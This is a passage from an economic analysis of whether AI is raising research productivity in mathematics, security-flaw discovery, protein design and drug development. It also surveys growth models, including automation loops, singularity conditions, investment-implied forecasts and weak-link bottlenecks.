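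The acceleration appears whichever list one uses. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including 90 of the ProofAtlas 500. OpenAI said it had completely solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the papers' results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

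These results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical one used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all 4,000 would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. A few of the hardest results probably cost far more. Even so, the average cost per problem would often be less than a mathematician's monthly salary.

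Understanding the proofs is now the slow step. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that almost nobody had yet understood any of them. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. A Lean certificate establishes that the theorem is true, but an engineer or another mathematician can't learn from it what to do with the idea.

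Checking is also harder when a proof exists only in ordinary prose. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes 30 mathematicians meeting at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems, of which seven passed. Assigning three expert graders to each problem is feasible for ten problems but not for thousands.

### Software flaws and faster algorithms

A computer can also quickly check whether a program has a security flaw or whether one algorithm runs faster than another, but only the search for security flaws has clearly sped up as mathematics did.

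*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, collected long series of public discoveries and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. AI accounts for many of the additional discoveries in both projects.

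The same note examined seven measures of progress in algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, kept improving by around 50 rating points a year. Gurobi, a commercial program that solves scheduling and planning problems, became 13 percent faster in 2022 and 0.6 percent faster in 2025. Two of the measures track how fast people can train small AI models. Both include contributions from AI, but those contributions were not unusually large.

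The note offers several possible explanations. People may have spent much more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, and AI companies may be keeping their better algorithms secret. Some problems may also suit language models better than others. A long search of a large, old program will find more flaws because many remain undiscovered, while a chess engine that programmers have tuned for over a decade has few easy improvements left. If this last explanation is right, AI helps most where people have neglected a tedious but feasible search, and such gains could run out.

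These figures stop in August, and similar figures for mathematics went out of date within months. In August the note listed only three problems, from five well-known lists, that AI had helped to solve in 2026, and described this as weak evidence. Most of the solutions in the December count came later. The absence of an acceleration in algorithms by the summer is therefore a poor guide to what the series will look like in a year. It is better evidence that easy checking is not enough by itself to produce an acceleration.

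### Proteins that bind

An invention in biology has to be made and tested. OpenAI describes such a test in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many medicines work because one protein sticks to another and blocks or activates it. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model, designed small proteins intended to stick to five chosen targets, using reasoning and ordinary computer code instead of the specialised models biologists normally use.

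Ifeng's *OpenAI says GPT-6 can design protein structures independently* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of the two rounds of laboratory work OpenAI did with the protein company Onava.

| What the model designed | Number tested | Number that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new small proteins, for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
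| New sequences for parts of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The 10.9 percent figure is the most informative because these proteins were new. In the other two experiments, the model started from antibodies that already bound their targets, so much of the work was already done. At least one new protein succeeded for each of the five targets. GPT-6.2 proposed only the shapes of these proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

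Ifeng compares the result with the 19 percent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing proteins. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments. On a computer-based test, 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. But OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, on an earlier protein model, that computer-only evaluations are often of limited value because nobody knows whether a better score makes a model more useful in practice.

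At a hit rate of 10.9 percent, a laboratory has to test about nine designs to find one that binds, and at 19 percent about five. This difference saves little time when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs in one batch. The more important change may be that a biologist without training in protein design can describe what is needed in plain language. That would let more people attempt such work, which would count as more research effort in the idea production function.

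A protein that binds its target is also a long way from being a medicine, because success at binding doesn't directly affect the other requirements. The protein must survive in the body, reach the right tissue and cause no serious harm, and blocking its target must help patients.

### Drugs and clinical trials

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and only about one candidate in ten succeeds. Human trials have three main phases. Phase I tests mainly for safety, usually in a small group. Phase II tests for early signs that the drug works, and phase III tests its effectiveness in many patients.

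The best-known figures on AI-derived drug candidates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024). By the end of 2023, 24 such candidates had completed phase I and 21 had succeeded, a rate of 80 to 90 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry historically. Ten had completed phase II and four had succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. Jayatunga and colleagues calculate that if both rates held and the phase III success rate stayed the same, the share of candidates that pass all three phases would rise from 5–10 percent to about 9–18 percent.

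So the industry might get nearly twice as many drugs from the same number of candidates. This would be a large rise in research productivity, but the evidence is thin. A result of 21 successes out of 24 is consistent with a true success rate of about 68 to 97 percent, which is still above the historical range. The phase II result, four out of ten, is consistent with a rate of 12 to 74 percent, so AI could have made candidates much better or much worse. Companies may also have used AI first on biological targets that researchers already understood well, where safety problems are less common.

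The difference between the phases makes sense because AI is good at designing molecules with suitable chemical properties, which should cause fewer problems in phase I. Drugs fail in phase II mostly because their target does not matter enough to the disease. Choosing a better target requires knowing how the disease works in people, and much of that knowledge is not in any dataset.

So far, AI has saved time in drug development mainly before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a drug candidate for a disease that scars the lungs. It then took almost four more years to get the first results from a phase II trial, in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Approval requires larger and longer trials.

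This also explains why AlphaFold has not shortened clinical trials. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years, so AlphaFold has saved structural biologists a lot of work. But knowing the shape mainly helps researchers design a molecule that fits the protein. Trials are slow because doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see what happens. Doctors can't learn from a protein's predicted shape whether a drug will prevent heart attacks over the next three years.

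The Covid vaccines show how little time the design step can take. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence about two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Design took less than 1 percent of the time between publication and authorisation. The trials were exceptionally fast for reasons unrelated to design methods. Governments paid for factories in advance, the phases overlapped, and the virus was spreading so widely that infections in the placebo group accumulated quickly.

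AI could shorten trials indirectly by producing drugs that work much better. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect it is designed to detect, so a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients, who would take less time to recruit. The follow-up period would not necessarily shrink, especially for slow diseases or rare side effects.

It is too early to treat the lack of approved drugs as evidence against AlphaFold. The version that made it famous became widely available in 2021. At the usual pace, a drug whose development began then would reach patients between 2031 and 2036.

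### From a discovery to economic output

A discovery raises output only if somebody can use it to make something better or cheaper, and its importance to researchers is a poor guide to whether anyone can. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues rate the result's significance as unprecedented and its practical use as "none". Some algorithms that previously worked with very high probability can now work with certainty, but the older versions were already fast. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

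Proofs like these add little to output partly because people already believed the results. In 2025, anyone could already write software that assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also doesn't give firms a better method, because it implies that for many planning and scheduling problems no fast method can do better than the ones already known. It does save researchers from looking for one.

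An improvement to a very useful tool can still have no practical use. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is used in mobile phones and medical scanners. OpenAI's model found a way to compute it in fewer steps than anyone had managed since the 1960s. Based on Aaronson's approximate running time, the new method would save less than a trillionth of the work on a signal with a trillion data points, before counting its overheads. He does not expect anyone to use it soon.

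Aaronson nevertheless objects to judging mathematics this way. He has no doubt that people would find some practical uses for the 372 results once they understood the ideas in all of them. Past examples support his view, but the delays vary enormously. Euler proved the main theorem behind RSA encryption in 1763, and RSA was invented in 1977. Between 2004 and 2006, mathematicians worked out how to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than previously thought necessary, and American regulators approved medical scanners based on the idea in 2017, more than a decade later. AI might shorten this delay by looking for applications itself, but the scanners also needed engineers, factories and regulatory approval.

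Discoveries with an immediate use can also have small effects, because they improve one part of a larger process. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which reduced total training time by 1 percent. Discoveries of security flaws have risen much faster than the harm those flaws cause. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45 percent from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose 10 percent. Fixing a flaw prevents losses but does not by itself make the software produce more.

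Much of the benefit of medicine never appears in GDP. A drug that gives retired people five more healthy years adds its sales to GDP, but it may slightly lower GDP *per person*, because more people are alive who no longer work. AI could therefore transform medicine without breaking the growth trend. Inventions that lower costs throughout the economy, such as cheaper energy, better materials and more capable robots, are the most likely to affect that trend. In these fields, as in medicine, a computer can suggest a design, but somebody still has to build and test it.

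### What evidence would settle the question

The number of papers will not show whether research productivity is rising, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain more new results. Monthly submissions to the main preprint server in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, nearly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July.

Better evidence would come from performance measures that long predate AI, such as crop yields, the cost of storing a unit of electricity or the number of new drugs approved. The August note refers to a collection that tracks the cost of 66 technologies. Its series end in 2013, so they are a useful baseline but would need extending to the present. If research productivity rose, improvement would speed up across many of these series at about the same time.

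Faster improvement alone would not show that AI had made research more productive, because spending might have risen too. A test would have to divide the rate of improvement by research effort, as Bloom and colleagues did, and count the computing that AI uses as part of that effort. Comparing fields that adopted AI early with similar fields that adopted it late would also help. If only the early adopters sped up, a general boom in research funding would be a less likely cause.

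For drugs, the phase II success rate would give an earlier signal than approvals, but it would require a sample much larger than ten. Distinguishing a true success rate of 50 percent from the usual 40 with reasonable confidence would take results for about 190 AI-derived candidates.

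## Models in which economic growth becomes explosive

If AI makes research more productive in many fields, the effect on GDP still depends on what people do with the extra output. They can consume it all, or spend part of it on machines, chips and research that produce still more output. Economists have built models to find out when this reinvestment makes growth "explosive", meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. The equations are fairly simple, but the results depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

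### Machines that build machines

Saving alone can't keep an ordinary economy growing. A factory owner who buys a second set of machines but hires nobody to run them gains very little, because labour is now the scarce input. Trammell and Korinek ask what changes if machines can do everything that workers do. In the simplest case output is

Y = A·K + B·L

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B what each of them produces in a year. Machines can now build machines, so capital reproduces itself and the size of the workforce no longer limits growth. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, then once machines produce nearly everything,

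growth rate of K = s·A − d

Suppose that each machine produces output worth half its own value every year, owners reinvest 40 percent of output, and 10 percent of machines wear out annually. The economy then grows at 10 percent a year without any new inventions. If better designs also raise A, the output per unit of capital, by 5 percent a year, A doubles in 14 years and growth reaches 30 percent. Growth becomes explosive even though technology advances at a constant rate and AI does no research.

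Scarce natural resources might limit explosive growth. Their owners currently receive less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek calculate growth if that share stays at 5 percent while machines do all the work. Growth then settles at a steady rate of TFP growth divided by 0.05. With TFP growing at 1 percent a year and a workforce of constant size, output would grow at 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where capital earns a third of income. Scarce natural resources can therefore prevent growth from accelerating forever and still leave it more than ten times faster than without automation.

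A century of automation has had no such effect. Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones offered an explanation in 2019, which Trammell and Korinek restate. Output requires many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and machines can do some of them while only people can do the rest. When engineers automate another task, the workers who did it move to the remaining ones, so people get more done on the tasks that limit output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, automating 1 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year raises output per worker by 2 percent a year.

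On this account, steady automation produces the growth trend. Raising growth from 2 to 3 percent would require automating 1.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth becomes explosive only if machines take over every task, or if they take over tasks so quickly that the economy can't build enough machines to do them all. In the second case, which Korinek worked out with Donghyun Suh, people still do some automatable work, and an extra machine again directly substitutes for an extra worker.

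### Automating research

If AI takes over all research while production still needs people, research effort grows with the capital stock, which grows with output, which grows with technology. This closed loop, like those described earlier, accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. For the whole economy r is about one third, so on that figure automated research would amplify the growth that comes from a rising population but would not make growth explosive. With the population growing at 1 percent a year, long-run TFP growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

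The first years could look very different. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of chips has doubled about every ten months. If virtual researchers could do all of the world's research and their number kept doubling at that pace, technology would eventually double every two and a half years with an r of one third. The US economy spends less than 2 percent of GDP on computers and similar equipment, so such a boom could run for some time before it ran short of money or workers to build chips. But the boom would depend on rising spending and would fade when spending stopped growing.

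The value of r might also change once software does the research. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as research employed more people, the average ability of researchers fell, which makes returns to research look lower than they are. A company running copies of its best AI system for research wouldn't have this problem. After correcting for it, Ekerdt and Wu put r at about 0.6.

Other considerations weigh against explosive growth. Some research has to happen in sequence, and past a certain point more researchers don't help. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this objection to AI research. Firms also have less incentive to invent if rivals will overtake them within weeks, because they profit from being ahead. In one version of their model, Aghion, Jones and Jones find that automating part of research lowers growth for this reason.

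Research and production need not be fully automated for growth to explode, because partial automation of one can make up for a shortfall in the other. Trammell and Korinek's condition can be rearranged as

(capital's share of research × r) + capital's share of production > 1

Capital's share of production is currently about a third. With research fully automated and r at one third, the left-hand side is two thirds, and capital's share would have to double before growth exploded. With Ekerdt and Wu's figure of three fifths for r, it would only have to rise to 40 percent. A modest difference in the estimated returns to research therefore greatly changes how much of the physical economy machines must take over before growth explodes.

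A similar loop ran for most of human history, when higher output let more people survive and the larger population produced more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size, which is a pattern of explosive growth. This pattern ended when families in richer countries began having fewer children. Capital that can do research would restore the link between output and ideas, because owners can turn higher output into more machines.

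### The technological loop and the economic loop

The models above treat technology as a single quantity, but the boom loop begins in one small industry. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek therefore divide research into sectors that raise one another's productivity. In what they call the technological loop, better software makes AIs more effective at designing chips, and better chips run more AIs that write software. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

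A stripped-down case with two research sectors, AI software and chips, shows how the condition works. The amount of work AI can do is

AI labour = software efficiency × chip efficiency × number of chips

A 1 percent rise in any of these raises AI labour by 1 percent. Suppose that AI does all of the software research, 5 percent of chip research and 5 percent of the work of producing goods and services, and that the number of human researchers stays constant. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, three things follow:

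- Effort in software research rises by 1 percent, which in time raises software efficiency by r percent, where r is the returns to software research.
- Effort in chip research rises by only 0.05 percent. But r for chips is about 5, so chip efficiency rises by 0.25 percent.
- Output rises by 0.05 percent. If firms spend a constant share of output on chips, they buy 0.05 percent more of them.

An initial 1 percent has become r + 0.25 + 0.05 percent. If that is more than 1, each trip round the loop returns more than went in, and growth accelerates. So the condition is

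r (software) + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 > 1

which holds if r for software is above 0.70. On fixed chips it would have to be above 1. The general rule, with power functions like these, is to multiply each sector's r by the share of its research that AI does, add these up, and add the share of production that AI does. Trammell and Korinek's condition is the same rule with one research sector.

A little automation outside software can matter so much because of the chip term. Automating 5 percent of chip research adds 0.25 to the sum, whereas automating 5 percent of the research in an average industry, with r at one third, adds less than 0.02. The figure of 5 for chips may be too high, because it credits the chip industry alone for progress that may have relied on advances in optics, chemistry and software. If the true figure is 2, the chip term falls to 0.1 and software's r has to exceed 0.85.

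Crossing the threshold does not determine how fast growth accelerates. The table shows how long the two-sector equations take to reach an infinite value, or singularity. At the start, software efficiency triples every year and chip efficiency grows 35 percent a year. The number of chips stays constant, which switches off the economic loop.

| r for software | Chips never improve | Chips improve, with AI doing 5 percent of the research |
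|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | never | never |
| 0.8 | never | about 70 years |
| 1 | never | about 7 years |
| 1.25 | about 4.5 years | under 3 years |

Most estimates of r for AI software have a range that includes both 0.8 and 1.25. These estimates are therefore compatible with a singularity in three years or in the lifetime of the children of today's children, and a slightly lower r rules one out. Any date from such a model depends mostly on the value assumed for r.

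### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research, together with 5 percent automation in the other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. They add that bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. There is a long dispute about whether it would, centered on the slowest tasks in an economy.

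The six years begin once software research is fully automated, and the simulation does not estimate how long it will take to reach that point. Full automation has not happened yet, since agents still need people's help with much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may keep doing research that AI could automate for a while, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change.

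It also depends on the trends in AI progress still holding when AI does the research. Like the estimates of r, these trends come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and returns could be lower once the supply of chips grows more slowly.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the loop modelled by Davidson and colleagues starts with AI that can already do research as well as a person and makes it cheaper to run. Doubling its efficiency gives twice as many researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer, and presumably would if that were more productive. That is a fair point about what they might attempt, but the model does not estimate how hard greater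 intelligence is to achieve.

In the equations, software efficiency and output become infinite on the same date, but until shortly before then output rises far less. If AI does 5 percent of production, AI labour has to double 20 times, a millionfold increase, for output to double once. A millionfold is also the low end of Forethought's guess at how far software can improve before it reaches its ceiling. If the boom ended there, after six years, output would have grown by an extra 12 percent a year, and growth would then return to its earlier rate. People would remember it as the greatest boom in history, but in the terms used at the start, it would be a rise in the level of output rather than in its long-run growth rate.

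That calculation keeps AI's share of production at 5 percent throughout, which is probably too pessimistic, since firms with nearly free AI labour would find more uses for it. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that abundant intelligence may give a tremendous boost to invention and production if people deploy it throughout the economy.

For now, even 5 percent looks much too high. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If AI labour had accounted for 5 percent of production and firms had used all of that capacity, output would have risen by about 8 percent from this source alone. American output has grown far more slowly, so either much of the capacity is idle or AI's effective share of production is still well below 1 percent.

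### What "singularity" means in an equation

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. He argues that a model with a singularity can still be useful, just as exponential growth describes a colony of bacteria well until the food runs out. If AI improved along the predicted curve for a few years and then levelled off a million times higher, the model would have predicted most of what mattered. Some factor that the model leaves out must start to limit growth by the date of the singularity.

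Ord's main contribution is to account for the fact that AI improves in rounds. The usual equations treat progress as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company designs a model, trains it, and uses it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time". Finitely many rounds can't make AI infinitely capable, however large the gain in each. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

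He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because manufacturing the chips takes time. The first four doublings take three years and nine months, the same as before. After that, computers become 16 times faster every year, so growth is exponential and no singularity occurs.

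With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces this kind of growth, which accelerates without reaching a singularity, whereas in the standard equations any acceleration ends in one.

Someone worried about losing control of AI may care little whether the curve is vertical or only extremely steep. The generation time matters more for economic growth, because most of the economy's rounds are long. Software can go through a round in weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build and a power station often takes longer. The times in the two-sector table are calculated as if every better chip replaced the old ones at once. Allowing a few years for replacement would lengthen the times in the last column, most of all where the singularity arrives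 soonest.

The acceleration may also be temporary for reasons unrelated to generation time. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if growth speeds up while human labour and other outside inputs stay fixed. They stress that this condition can hold for a time and then fail as some input runs short, though they would still consider such a spurt notable.

### Models that start from spending

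Epoch AI's GATE model, which Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2025, simulates the whole chain. Users set assumptions about how much computing power AI needs to take over a given share of tasks, how fast chips and algorithms improve, and how costly it is to expand investment quickly. The model then calculates how much firms invest, how much of the economy they automate and how fast output grows. The results depend as much on the user's settings as on the equations, so there is no single forecast to compare with the six-year result. Trammell and Korinek group GATE with other calibrated models in which research is almost fully automated within several years and growth is rapid afterwards, and they caution that some elements are speculative.

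Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, work backwards instead in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). They ask what technology companies must expect in order to spend as much as they do.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
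| As a percentage of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

The model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. In the AI sector, the profit-maximising amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so a firm that suddenly wants far more data centres must believe that each will produce more. Wachter and Wachter assume that firms invest until the last dollar just breaks even. They calculate that productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending planned for 2027. This is smaller than the sevenfold rise in annual investment because the spending adds to the capital firms already have.

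Without another jump, the economy grows an extra 5 percentage points in total by 2030, or a little over one point a year. That is somewhat less than the productivity revival of 1995 to 2004 added to annual growth in output per hour. Wachter and Wachter think companies are also betting on more jumps of the same size, and they assume a 50 percent chance of one in each of two years. If both happened, productivity in the AI sector would reach about 20 times its starting level. Across their scenarios, the extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI's share of the economy ranges from 8 to 39 percent. They call their most extreme scenario "singularity", although growth in it remains finite, and their introduction puts its extra growth at about 40 points. Spread over four years, that is about 9 percent a year, which is very high for the United States but similar to China's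 growth during its boom years.

They infer from share prices that the chance of another jump after 2030 is about 4 percent a year. They expect long-run growth to average roughly 7 percent a year. A 4 percent chance of a 170 percent gain adds just under 7 percent a year to that average, but in 24 years out of 25 there is no jump.

An advantage of this approach is that it uses decisions that cost real money. However, it measures what companies expect, and companies have been wrong together before, most memorably about those telecommunications networks. Some may also be spending to avoid falling behind a rival, in which case the last dollar need not break even for the industry as a whole. The figures are also rough, because the investment is worldwide while GDP is for the US only, none of the five firms has given official guidance for 2027, and the 2022 figure includes warehouses and offices.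 Wachter and Wachter point out that removing these would make the implied jump larger.

More importantly for the boom loop, AI does not improve itself in this model. Productivity jumps happen at random, and their probability does not depend on how good AI already is. High investment is therefore evidence that companies expect AI to be very profitable, but it does not show whether they expect a feedback loop or simply a valuable product.

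### Which of these results the February argument needs

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might or might not. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex was news about software research, where the growth models' predictions are least certain. A coding agent that helps build its successor is evidence of progress in automating research, but it bears on production only if automated researchers go on to design robots and other machines that could replace human labour. Trammell and Korinek think this could well happen, and that a burst of research that would otherwise fade could have permanent effects by making full automation arrive sooner.

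Growth can keep rising only if the loops sum to more than 1 and AI does enough of the work outside software to raise GDP before the loop reaches a ceiling. Pethokoukis did not predict ever-rising growth in February. A return to the growth rates of the 1990s, or a lasting rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent, requires much less.

Loops that sum to less than 1 still amplify growth from other sources. If outside sources such as extra spending on chips add 10 percent a year to AI labour, and the loops sum to S, AI labour eventually grows at 10/(1 − S) percent a year. That is 20 percent when S is 0.5 and 50 percent when S is 0.8. If AI did a tenth of production, 50 percent growth in AI labour would add about 4 percentage points to annual GDP growth for as long as spending on chips kept rising. A moderate boom therefore doesn't require the loops to sum to 1, and a loop at 0.8 that reached a tenth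 of the economy would raise GDP more over a decade than a loop at 1.05 confined to the AI companies.

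## The objection that the slowest tasks set the pace

A loop confined to the AI companies would do little for GDP, because the rest of the economy would still depend on things that AI had not made cheaper. Many economists expect this to restrain growth even if AI keeps improving quickly, and Pethokoukis listed it as one of the brakes in his reply to Shumer. The most careful versions of the objection allow for explosive growth but imply that it would take decades to build up.

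### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did when the piece was written, while factories need far less labour per product than they used to. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or musicians would leave for other work. So concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

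The same process slows growth. Suppose people start by spending half their income on goods and half on services, and always want the same quantity of services for each unit of goods. Output per worker rises by 6 percent a year in goods and not at all in services. The economy grows at 3 percent at first, because only half of spending goes on goods. After 12 years, goods take half as much labour to make, some workers have moved into services, and goods account for only a third of spending, so growth has fallen to 2 percent. After 36 years it is 0.7 percent, and income never quite doubles from its starting level, however productive goods production becomes.

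This result depends on people wanting the two in fixed proportions. Recording let one performance reach millions of listeners, so anyone content with a recording could avoid paying the rising price of concerts. As one good gets cheaper, people spend more on it if they switch to it readily enough, which means an elasticity of substitution above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts towards the good that stays expensive.

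Computers seem to have an elasticity below 1. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent (Jones and Tonetti 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I*). Computing power grew rapidly over that time, but its price fell even faster. The share would rise if AI took over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh its falling price, so it is worth watching now that spending on data centres has grown so much.

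### What free tasks would be worth

Christopher Tonetti and Charles Jones, who both work at Stanford, call a task that output cannot do without a "weak link". The idea goes back partly to a model by Michael Kremer, named after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI made some tasks free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, and the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

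(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − s). This is Amdahl's law again, applied to tasks in the economy instead of steps in a research project.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | up 0.9% | up 2% | up 6% |
| 30% (roughly all cognitive work) | up 17% | up 43% | 2.9 times |
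| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the last few tasks add the most to output. Making the first half of the economy free doubles output, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent. Even the gain in the middle row would be large. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* does a similar calculation and finds that the gain from cognitive work, spread over a decade, would add about 3.5 percent a year. But the gain would be a one-time rise in the level of output.

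The elasticity matters at least as much as the share. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. A survey of many studies arrived at 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also reflect firms replacing people with machines. However, all of them come from ordinary changes in prices and wages. Economists have never observed a third of the economy's inputs becoming free, so applying these estimates to that case is a large extrapolation.

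The formula also leaves the freed resources idle. In Jones and Tonetti's example, AI takes over half of all labour, worth a third of GDP, and output rises by only about 19 percent. The displaced workers would presumably look for other jobs. If they all moved into physical work, were as productive as the people already doing it, and shared the same equipment, the gain would be about 48 percent. If every freed resource could move just as easily, the factor at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 1/(1 − s)², which means a 4 percent gain for software and a hundredfold increase for a share of 90 percent. A bookkeeper needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the gain would probably start near the lower figures and move towards the higher ones.

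### The simulated growth paths

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened, because machines would have kept improving only at a fixed set of tasks that mattered less and less to total output.

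These figures rest on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They had OpenAI's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The simulations of future growth use a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches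 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

These numbers are preliminary. By May, Jones had revised the fast path so that growth reaches 13 percent instead of nearly 10. The simulation begins in 2020, and American growth since then has averaged well below 4 percent a year, so if the economy enters the fast path, it will do so later than the model assumes.

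Both versions contain a feedback loop that eventually outweighs the weak links. In the slow version, growth approaches 19 percent a year in the very long run if the population grows by 1 percent a year, but weak links make this take an extremely long time. Jones sums this up by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly!" If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth instead eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow version, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so whether some tasks always need people hardly affects growth this century.

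### How quickly machines take over the remaining tasks

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of this model but disagrees mainly about speed, forecasting growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from modern AI. The post also argues that once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity between their tasks and the machines' tasks stops mattering.

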